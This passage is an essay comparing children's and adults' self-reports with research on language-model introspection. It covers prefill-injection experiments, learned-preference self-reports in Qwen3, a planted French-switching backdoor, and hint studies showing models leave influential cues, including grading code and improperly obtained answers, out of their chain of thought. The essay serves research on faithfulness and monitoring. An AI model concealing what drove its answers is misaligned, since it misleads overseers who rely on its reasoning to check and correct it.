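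Tang and colleagues suspected that the format of the questions caused part of the children's difficulty. In an earlier study by Tang and others, four- to six-year-olds were right 81% of the time when asked which of two things they had known longer, but only 44% when asked whether they had known something yesterday. The first question offered a choice and the second required a yes or no, which might have explained the difference. In the 2016 experiments, both questions therefore offered a choice. Children aged three to five learned that imaginary animals called grambees eat grass and, a week later, that others called wugs sleep in the sand. The children still did better when asked which they had learned "a longer time ago" than when asked which they had learned "before today". They were also as accurate about when they had learned facts and movements as about when they had coloured pictures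 and posed for photos.

So children's trouble with words like "yesterday" probably explains some of the original finding, but it can't explain all of it. In a summary of later research, Taylor reports that young children also struggle to say whether they have known the colour name "green" for longer than "chartreuse", which they learned a minute earlier. In the grambee study, the children had two memorable lessons to compare, but few people remember learning the word "green".

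Other results vary with the lesson. In *I Remember When You Taught Me That!*, several days after a lively, interactive lesson, most of 60 preschoolers could say how they had learned at least some facts. In the first study of *That was last time!*, 30 four- and five-year-olds learned the facts they were taught but had great difficulty reporting how they had learned them, even immediately afterwards. Four-year-olds can evidently report how they learned something some of the time, but not reliably.

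### Does a language that marks sources help?

In Turkish, a speaker who describes a past event has to show how he knows about it. "Babam eve geldi" means my father came home and I saw it. "Babam eve gelmiş" means he came home, but I heard about it or inferred it, perhaps from his car in the garage. Turkish children start using the ending -di before they are two and -miş a few months later. If practice in stating sources teaches children to keep track of them, Turkish children should have an advantage.

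Kandemirci and colleagues gave their bag task to 50 Turkish-speaking and 50 English-speaking children aged three and four. The average scores were similar, at 57% for the Turkish speakers and 61% for the English speakers. An earlier comparison found no advantage for speakers of Korean, which also marks sources in its grammar.

Within the Turkish group, children who used the "I saw it" ending more consistently when retelling a story did score higher on the source task, even after the researchers took vocabulary into account. Use of the other ending was not related to their scores. The correlation might mean that grammar helps, but it might also mean that children who pay attention to sources learn the ending sooner. Turkish children can't explain why they chose one ending over the other until they are about five or six, years after they begin to use them. Using these endings correctly is therefore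 weak evidence that a child understands sources. The same caution applies to models, which learn phrases like "I read that" and "apparently" from human text.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

If models developed as children do, they would report facts before they could report where the facts came from. They would act on the reliability of a source before they could name it, and they would treat newly learned facts as old ones.

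Chatbots offer an unusual way to test reality monitoring. A developer can write part of a model's reply in advance (prefilling), and the model then continues as if it had written those words itself. Lindsey used this to test whether Claude models can tell their own words from planted ones. The model read a sentence and was supposed to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically, and correctly, said it was an accident.

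A model could get this right without remembering what it intended. It could reread the sentence, work out what it would probably have said, and notice that "bread" is an unlikely answer. This would be like choosing a newspaper by its politics. Or it could check its internal activity from just before the reply, which may hold a trace of the word it was about to produce.

To separate these possibilities, Lindsey altered that earlier activity by adding the internal pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. He left the text unchanged and asked the same question. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why it had come to mind. He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and ran several controls. For comparison, he added the pattern for a different random word to check that the effect depended on a match with the planted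 word. Adding the matching pattern after the planted word did not have a similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the largest effects, though many of the other models showed some.

The model's answer therefore depends on its internal activity before the reply as well as on the text. That is good evidence of grounding, as defined earlier. The model's behavior also resembles the way people conclude that a word came from someone else when they find no trace of having thought of it. Lindsey's intervention plants a false trace, and the model then says the word was its own.

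It is less clear that the trace is an intention. Adding "bread" while the model reads a sentence might make the sentence seem more about bread, and "bread" might then fit as a natural reply if the model reconsidered what it would have said. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but it could do that and still misjudge what the sentence is about. He acknowledges that a model could draw on anything between the raw text and a fully formed intention.

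The planted words were also random, so most were easy to recognise as odd. A harder test would mix the model's own replies with planted words that it might well have chosen. This would show whether models, like the adults in Garrison and colleagues' study, are more likely to disown their own words than to claim someone else's.

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an internal pattern with the text they are reading. While Opus 4.1 read a sentence, he added the pattern for an unrelated word. The model could often name the word when asked what it was thinking about, and could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to do that instead. All the models did much better than chance. But the Opus models did considerably worse without the instruction "Answer immediately", so this ability, like a four-year-old's, depends heavily on how one asks.

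### What the prompt said and what training taught

Most of what a model says about the world comes either from its training or from the current conversation. Text in the conversation remains available while the model writes, so it can in principle look back and find the line a fact came from. But training leaves only small changes to the parameters, so the model may learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia without keeping a record of the pages it learned this from.

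Adults, too, often forget how they learned a fact but still know it, a change psychologists call the remember-to-know shift. A model may start out knowing nearly everything it learned in training without remembering learning it. If so, when someone asks where it learned a fact, it has to infer a plausible source. It might say that it probably read about a chemical reaction in a textbook, and be right, because that is where people usually write about such things. The answer would be accurate but not based on a memory of learning the fact.

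Lindsey's experiments do not test whether models can tell these two kinds of knowledge apart, but the studies of children suggest how to test this. A model that always answers "from my training data" would often be right, just as a child with only one source can say "I saw it" without understanding why that matters. A fair test therefore needs both sources. Researchers could put some facts in the prompt and use others that the model learned only in training, then find the source of each answer by deleting the line from the prompt and asking again. If the model can no longer answer, it was relying on the prompt.

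Researchers could also copy Haigh and Robinson's third experiment. A user would supply notes, the model would answer questions from them, and the user would then admit to writing the notes carelessly. A model that tracks its sources should become less confident in the answers it took from the notes, but stay confident in those it could have given without them. If it did this but still named the wrong source when asked, its results would match the children's. Models sometimes use a hint in the prompt and leave it out of their explanation, but this alone doesn't show whether they lack the ability to track sources or the ability to report them.

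A different experiment could test the prediction that new knowledge feels old: train a model on a few new facts, then ask which ones it learned recently. Invented animals like grambees would be a poor choice, because the model could guess that anything so obscure must be new. A better approach would be to train two copies from the start, giving one copy fact A early and fact B late, and the other copy the reverse. If each copy could say which fact it had learned later, the facts themselves could not explain why the copies' answers differed. The same design could include general and specific facts, to test whether models share the illusion that Sutherland and Cimpian found.

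One reason to expect models to fail this test differs from the reasons psychologists give for children's failures. A four-year-old who says "I've always known that" was present at the lesson and often remembers parts of it. A model that says the same might have no memory of learning the fact. Predicting the next word rarely requires knowing when something was learned, so training does little to make a model keep track.

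## Solving a problem before being able to say how

A child can work out 18 + 24 − 24 by adding 24 to 18 and then subtracting it again, or by noticing that the two 24s cancel and answering 18. The shortcut is so much quicker that her answering time usually shows which method she used, even if she describes a different one. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, used problems of this form, A + B − B, to test whether children discover the shortcut before they can report it.

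The study began with 39 German second graders and continued with the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. The children had one session a week for eight weeks. In four of the sessions, one group received 20 problems that the shortcut solves, while the other received 10 such problems and 10 ordinary ones, such as 18 + 24 − 7.

After each problem, the children explained how they had solved it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how the researchers combined these explanations with videotapes and answering times. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said she hadn't added or subtracted, they recorded a shortcut. If she answered just as fast and showed no sign of calculating, but said she had worked out the sum, they recorded an "unconscious shortcut". "Unreported shortcut" would be a more cautious name, since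 the timing shows only that her account was wrong.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported using it. Their solution times dropped abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unreported shortcut to less than 3 seconds on the problem where they first used it. In the group that practised only on shortcut problems, unreported shortcuts made up 80% of the last three trials before the first report, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole.

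The children probably already had the words to describe the shortcut when they first used it. According to *Unconscious Insights*, 80% of them reported it within five trials of first using it, which is too soon to have learned much new vocabulary. Some may have known what they were doing but felt that skipping the sum was cheating, and answering times can't rule that out. But it would be odd for so many children to get over their embarrassment after so few problems.

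Children in the same group did not always keep using the shortcut once they could describe it. They used it for the rest of the session in which they first reported it, but a week later, fewer than 35% of them used it on each of the first four problems. By the end of that session, more than 90% were using it again. They also applied it too widely. In the last session, they used it more often than the other group both on problems where it works, such as A − B + B, and on problems where it doesn't, such as A + B + B.

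### A threshold for putting a strategy into words

Siegler and Araya later built a computer simulation of these children, called SCADS*. It starts with the ability to add and subtract and the fact that any number minus itself is zero. At first it works from left to right, and it finds the shortcut gradually. As calculating takes up less of its capacity, it begins to check the last two numbers early, and eventually it checks them before adding anything.

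In the simulation, a strategy becomes reportable when

number of uses × average time per use > threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 10. Ordinary calculation takes 12 seconds, so it passes the first time the simulation uses it. The shortcut takes 2.5 seconds, so it reaches 10 after four uses and passes on the fifth. A process that takes a tenth of a second would need more than 100 uses. Faster processes therefore need more uses before they can be reported. The number of uses multiplied by the average time is the total time spent on a strategy, so the rule means that a child can describe a strategy once she has spent enough time using it, however many problems that takes.

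Siegler and Araya ran the simulation 50 times with varied settings. It always discovered the shortcut, and in 81% of runs it also produced unreported shortcuts. These made up 60% of the last three trials before the first report and 7% of all trials, which is close to the children's 80% and 9%. But Siegler and Araya designed the simulation to reproduce the children's behaviour. Its success shows, as Siegler says, that mechanisms like these can produce the pattern, but children's minds might still work differently.

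The rule also can't be true of every skill. Fluent speakers choose between "a" and "the" thousands of times a week, so their total practice time would eventually pass any fixed threshold, yet most of them still can't explain how they choose. Practice may make a strategy easier to report only if the mind already holds it in a form that words can describe.

### Skills that run only as a whole

Karmiloff-Smith (1986), in *From meta-processes to conscious access*, proposed that children first learn skills in a form they can't put into words and re-encode them later. At first a skill is a procedure that can only run from beginning to end, like a tune someone can play only from the first note. The child can't inspect its parts or use them for anything else. Her mind then makes a more flexible but less detailed copy and keeps the original. This first copy lets her mind compare parts of different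 procedures, but she is still not conscious of them. She can talk about the skill only after further copying.

McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, repeats one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Young children use the phrase correctly. Later, a child may start to say "un de mouchoir" when she means exactly one, which is wrong but shows that she has begun to separate the two meanings. Eventually she goes back to "un mouchoir", but she now has a different kind of knowledge, which she may be able to put into words.

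In this theory, re-encoding has no fixed age and happens separately for each skill, once the child is already good at it. But skill doesn't always lead to awareness. Karmiloff-Smith cites a study by Böhme of German children learning how their language marks gender and possession. Children with greater awareness of these markings at the first test performed better five months later, while good performance at the first test predicted neither later performance nor later awareness. Karmiloff-Smith accepts that prompting children to notice and explain errors can sometimes improve their performance, but doubts that this is how they normally learn.

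In 1993, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that children learn a procedure and then re-encode it, while neural networks only learn the procedure. McClelland, whose network had learned about balance scales in much the same order as children, wrote in 2021 that this still seemed correct for standard networks. By then, researchers had built a network that could transform a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it. But the researchers had arranged the transformation, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children do this for themselves. A model that learned a skill and later became able to describe it, without any training in describing it, would be a possible exception to the 1993 claim.

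### Learning to choose without being told the reasons

Atkinson and colleagues looked for this in Qwen3, a family of open models. They created 100 characters who each choose between objects of one type. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines. Each character has five hidden weights from −100 to 100, one for each attribute of the object, such as its noise or price. The researchers drew these weights at random, so a model can't guess them from common sense.

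The researchers score an object by multiplying each weight by the attribute's position in its range, where 0 is the lowest value and 1 the highest, and adding the results. Suppose Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price, leaving aside the other three attributes. Machine A is quiet but expensive, at 0.2 on noise and 0.9 on price, and machine B is loud but cheap, at 0.8 and 0.3. A scores −20 − 36 = −56 and B scores −80 − 12 = −92, so Samsa prefers A. In training, the model saw descriptions of the two machines and the answer "A", but never the weights. The researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the original model.

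They then gave the model new choices and used logistic regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best explained its answers. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, and averaged its replies. Because the conversations were separate, the model couldn't infer the weights by looking back at its choices.

The correlation between the weights behind the model's choices and the character's true weights measures how well the model learned the character's preferences. The correlation between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reports measures how accurate its self-reports are. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. A model that learned the wrong preferences could still report them accurately.

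Like the second graders, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, could use a rule well before it could describe it. At checkpoint 1,000, it scored 0.82 for its decisions and only 0.25 for its reports. At checkpoint 3,000, its decision score was a little higher, at 0.92, but its report score had risen to 0.83, even though the researchers had trained it only on choices. Plunkett and colleagues, who devised the original task, found in 2025 that training on self-reports can also make them more accurate.

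However, Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings and chose one partly because it produced accurate reports. The experiment therefore shows that practice at choosing can lead to accurate reports, but not how often it does.

The delay also depended on how the model answered. In the main experiment, it had to state the weights immediately. When the same checkpoints could reason in writing first, their reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, although this was a single run. The model may have used the writing to imagine some choices and look for a pattern in them. If so, it was learning about itself roughly as an observer would, and its reports could be accurate before it had a more direct way of describing its preferences.

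### Smaller models that get it backwards

All five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, eventually scored about 0.9 for their decisions, but their reports varied much more. Before any training on the characters, every model except the smallest described its own choices better than chance, and the larger models were more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. For example, a model might choose a quiet washing machine because people usually want one, and report a preference for quietness for the same reason. When the models learned random preferences, these descriptions no longer matched their choices, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to regain its earlier accuracy.

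The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative scores, so their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices. Reports unrelated to the models' learned preferences should have scored about zero. The negative scores therefore suggest that the preferences influenced the reports, but in the wrong direction. Such reports would be grounded but inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

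In their experiments with Gemma 4, Google's open model family, only some runs of the larger, 31-billion-parameter model combined strong decisions with accurate reports. The two scores rose together in those runs, while the reports remained poor in the others. The larger models therefore did better in both families, but Gemma 4 did not show the delay between good decisions and accurate reports.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also found no clear delay between acquiring a behaviour and reporting it. A model learned to switch into French as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by training. Its self-reports almost never mentioned the behaviour until the model had acquired it, and then more than 50% of them did. This is evidence that the model was not just repeating its training data, because it had seen that data from the start. But the researchers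 tested only five checkpoints, so they could have missed a short delay.

### Where the model stores a preference

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3-32B), and each layer builds on the results of those before it. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another to see which layers the learned preferences depended on. At the later checkpoint, which gave accurate reports, the model's choices and reports depended on layers five or six places earlier than at the first checkpoint.

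They propose that a model can describe a preference only if it arises in an early enough layer for the model's existing verbal machinery to use it. On this account, a preference that arises later can still affect what the model does, but the model can't describe it.

To test this idea, the researchers controlled where a model could store the preferences. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 has 40 layers and gave poor reports when the researchers trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much better. The improvement might have come from training fewer parameters, so they also tried training only later layers. The reports then scored about zero or below. These experiments are the study's best evidence that location matters, because the researchers changed the location themselves and the accuracy of the reports changed with it.

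Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether choices and reports use the same parts of the adapter. If so, the reports are probably grounded. Otherwise, training may have produced the choices and the reports separately, a problem Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. The researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the late one. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting.

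The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 contributed most to reporting and layer 49 to choosing. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

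This is good evidence that the accurate reports are grounded, but the 32 pairs partly repeat a single comparison between two checkpoints, because every accurate adapter was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, the correlation between similarity and report accuracy was only 0.2. The scores of the two groups of adapters also overlapped, so the test can't reliably identify an individual accurate adapter. The researchers point out that an accurate adapter with a low score might be confabulating and happen to be right.

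### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can partly trace how a model does sums like the teacher's 27 + 38. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, while another works out the last digit. The two combine to give 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1.

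Anthropic suggests that the model learned to do sums in one way and to explain them in another. It can imitate written explanations of carrying, but no text describes how a network should add numbers in a single pass. The model therefore had to develop its own method, and nothing in training required its explanations to match that method. Adults also give conventional but false reasons for what they do, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the researchers may have missed some carrying, but the model's explanation still leaves out the two paths they did find.

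Other calculations may be easier for a model to report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for internal patterns that make a Claude model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. These patterns have most of their effect in the middle layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the order the calculation requires.

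The same study shows that a model can use information without putting it into this reportable form. To continue a passage with regular line breaks, a model has to keep track of line length. The model broke the lines in about the right place, but no patterns for numbers appeared. When the researchers asked it for the line length instead, the patterns appeared and it answered 46. When they replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with patterns for numbers in the sixties, its answer changed to 65, but where it broke its lines did not change.

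A model might therefore correctly say that it added 4 and 17 before doubling the result, but still be wrong about how it added them. Researchers could test such a report by replacing the pattern for 21 with the pattern for another number while the model answers, then asking what its first step produced. If the model names the new number, its report reflects the calculation it carried out. If it says 21, it has probably worked out the sum again from the question.

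### How close is the parallel?

Both the second graders and Qwen3-32B could use a rule before they could report it. That order alone is weak evidence that they are similar, because nobody can accurately report using a shortcut before they use it. The length of the delay is more informative, and it varies widely. Most children in the shortcut-only group needed no more than five trials to go from using the shortcut to reporting it. Qwen3-32B went through about 64,000 more training choices (32 per training step) between the two checkpoints. Gemma's successful runs had no delay.

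The mistakes don't match well either. A child who said she had added the numbers was usually describing how she had solved similar problems a few minutes earlier, so her report was out of date. An early checkpoint might make the same kind of mistake by reporting the common-sense preferences it had before training. Researchers could check this by comparing its reports with the untrained model's choices. But the backwards reports of the mid-sized models have no obvious equivalent among the children. Claude isn't known to have ever done mental arithmetic by carrying, so its account of carrying is better described as borrowed than out of date.

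The rule in SCADS* can't explain the results for models. A model sends every token through the same number of layers, so none of its strategies is faster than another when it answers with a single letter. Under the rule, only the number of uses could then make a difference, but the smaller Qwen3 models practised on the same characters as the largest one and their reports never became accurate.

Karmiloff-Smith's theory comes closer, because in both cases a skill becomes reportable when knowledge changes its form or place. But in her theory, the mind keeps the original procedure and adds a copy, while in Qwen3 the choices came to depend on earlier layers. She also holds that mastery triggers the change. The largest model's choices did become good before its reports did, but the 14-billion-parameter model reported better as soon as the researchers limited its training to early layers, without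 having to master the task first. Atkinson and colleagues don't know why the preferences moved to earlier layers in the largest model.

Children also learn from the problems they are trying to explain. A second grader who has used the shortcut on four problems may describe it on the fifth. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so Claude 3.5 Haiku could add numbers for millions of people without its explanation of how it adds them becoming any more accurate.

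## Invented explanations in adults and in models

A second grader who uses a shortcut but says she added the numbers will usually describe the shortcut correctly a few problems later. Adults also give false accounts of how they reached a judgement, and they often stick to them even when an experimenter tells them the true cause. So inventing a reason for an answer doesn't by itself make a model childlike.

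### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against adults' explanations. In two studies presented as consumer surveys, passers-by judged which of four garments was of the best quality. In one, 378 people compared nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose garments further to the right, and chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost.

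Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look. Knit and sheerness are sensible reasons to prefer a pair of stockings, but they can't explain these choices because the pairs were identical. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

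Embarrassment is a less likely explanation for another of their results. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers, more students reported an effect than the pairs could have influenced.

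Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and participants had to tie them together. Maier waited until they were stuck, then casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third of them reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that didn't help anyone solve the problem. All of these participants credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

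### Theories that everyone shares

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people answer such questions using general theories about what causes what, which they mostly share with others in their culture. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may not have examined his own mind. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nothing ruled out that reason in his case, such as his worst enemies being there.

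If so, people's explanations will be right when the true cause is also plausible. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will correctly say why. Outsiders who know only the basic facts should also explain a person's judgement about as well as the person can.

Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a long application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated four of the applicant's qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. The researchers worked out the true effects by comparing readers who had been given a detail with readers who hadn't. Separate observers, who never saw the application, guessed how each detail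 would affect someone's judgement.

The table shows how strongly the readers' reports correlated with the observers' guesses and with the true effects.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

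The readers were right about intelligence, where everybody knows that academic credentials should count, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports were close to the observers' guesses and had little relation to the truth.

The agreement about intelligence doesn't show that readers and observers reached their answers in the same way. Someone standing in the rain and someone reading a weather report may both correctly say that it is raining. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues for a similar reason that the comparison with observers is a confounded test. The shared mistakes are better evidence, because people who could see their own reasons should not make the same errors as people guessing from a summary. But each correlation compares average answers about only five details, so it can't show whether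 an individual reader understood her own judgement.

Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. But the two researchers were themselves poor at predicting which details would matter, and did no better than their participants, which suggests that psychologists rely on much the same theories as everyone else.

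### Reasons for a choice they didn't make

The stocking study shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but any one of them might have chosen the rightmost pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

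Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned later. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for the faces they had chosen. Some participants referred to features that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, so some of them still had access to part of their real reason. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

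This effect, called choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not that they invent reasons when nobody has tricked them. Once someone believes she chose the photo in her hand, it is sensible for her to look at it for reasons.

Lindsey's experiment with planted words is similar, but Claude usually disowned the word Lindsey had put in its reply. A random word like "bread" stands out more than a different face, so this result doesn't mean that Claude keeps better track of its choices than people do.

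People can even invent an explanation for an action when the part of the brain that controls speech has no information about its cause. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then pointed to a picture of a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His case shows that the speaking half can invent an explanation, but one patient with a very unusual brain can't show how often this happens in other people.

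### When people can say why

Several psychologists thought that Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that the theory was impossible to disprove and lacked a definition of the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. They also reanalysed the job applicant study and found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own reasons. They recommended asking when people have such access, rather than whether they ever do.

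In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered that people can reliably report information they paid attention to if they are asked before they forget it. If they never paid attention to the information, or are asked for something else, they have to guess. For example, a shopper can't remember why she chose differently from shoppers who saw another arrangement of stockings, because she never compared herself with them. Researchers in one of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed created the same problem by asking participants why they took more electric shock than average.

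Ericsson and Simon also note that in Maier's results, everyone who described more than one step remembered the hint, while the participants who said the solution had come to them in a single step didn't. But this doesn't explain why people who had seen the useless hint gave it the credit.

People's reports can be extremely accurate when given during a task. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, participants stated the rule they were using each time they sorted a card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But a stated rule is easy to follow, so we can infer little from this result about choices made without one.

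In 2025, Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested more ordinary choices in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed in nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

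About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which made their task easy. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision-making experts to predict the result for homes, and the experts' average guess was only 0.44.

The same study improved on the older comparison with observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately. The participants got no such bonus, but their average correlations were still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is hard to explain if people rely only on shared theories or only on observing their own choices.

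These findings don't contradict everything in Nisbett and Wilson. The size of a home is a plausible reason for choosing it, while the position of stockings on a table is not a plausible reason for choosing a pair. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People may also have known before the study that they hate traffic, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that such knowledge can give someone an advantage over observers. Observers with backgrounds similar to the participant's did no better than others, but this rules out only self-knowledge that people of similar backgrounds share. The Qwen3 experiments described earlier avoid the problem of prior self-knowledge by using random preferences.

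Accuracy may also depend on the kind of choice. In a college thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes. Only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that influenced them most, and guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered to a person, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the estimates.

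### A hint in the question

If models explain themselves as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did, they should give plausible reasons and leave out implausible ones, whatever determined their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models leave out true causes by adding cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. The position cue is much like the arrangement of stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

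Later experiments with planted hints follow the same plan. Suppose researchers ask a model whether Earth, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter. In a new conversation, they ask the same question but add that a professor thinks the answer is Saturn. The model now answers Saturn, and explains in its chain of thought that Saturn is made mostly of gas and spins very fast. Both statements are true, but they were also true when it chose Jupiter, so they don't explain why its answer changed.

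The researchers count the hint as having influenced this answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion as a reason, which it doesn't here. If the model had chosen Saturn both times, they would leave the question out because the hint made no visible difference. If they ask 200 questions and the model switches to the suggested answer on 60, mentioning the hint on 15 of those, its score is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

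Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so some switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose the model would have switched to the suggested answer on 6 of those 60 questions anyway. Even if it mentioned every hint that influenced it, it would then score only 54 out of 60, or 90%. Still, this design has an advantage over the stocking study. Unlike a shopper, a model in a new conversation has no memory of the earlier one, so researchers can ask it the same question with and without the hint.

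In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice exam questions with six types of hint. The suggested answer could appear as the user's opinion, as the model's own earlier answer, in a visual pattern, in the question's metadata (background information about a file), in the code that grades the answer, or in a message saying that someone had obtained it improperly. According to Young, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

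These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of the cues in its tests 59% of the time, while a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning did so only 7% of the time.

A rate of 25% is low, but none of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mentioned position. The comparison makes the models look better than they should, though, because a sentence that gives the answer is much harder to overlook than the order of four pairs of stockings. The interviewers also later asked the shoppers directly about position, whereas the rates for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 count only what the models wrote in their reasoning.

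### Implausible, embarrassing or simply left out

A model might fail to mention a hint for at least three reasons. It might confabulate, giving a more plausible reason because it can't detect that the hint influenced it. It might conceal the hint, meaning that it has the information but has learned to withhold it. Or it might omit the hint because its argument doesn't seem to need it, just as a student might explain photosynthesis without mentioning a textbook.

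The types of hint that models leave out could help to distinguish confabulation from concealment. Models that confabulate in the way Nisbett and Wilson describe should mostly leave out influences that seem implausible, such as a visual pattern, while models that conceal should mostly leave out influences that make them look bad, such as stolen answers or grading code.

Young used Chen and colleagues' six types of hint on 12 models and found neither pattern. Young had expected the models to be least open about metadata and grading code, but they were least likely to mention their own supposed earlier answers (35.5%) and the user's opinion (53.9%). Both are fairly ordinary reasons for favouring an answer and look less bad than using a stolen answer.

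Ericsson and Simon's account of attention suggests one explanation. To use an answer hidden in metadata or code, a model may have to find and read it, and that step can appear in its chain of thought. A user's opinion might make the model favour an answer without any such step. But the model might also have learned that it looks bad to agree with someone just because they said so, and might therefore conceal the opinion's influence.

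The figure for users' opinions is also uncertain. When Young used three methods to detect mentions in the same 10,276 influenced answers, the overall rates of mention differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between types of hint may therefore depend on the detection method.

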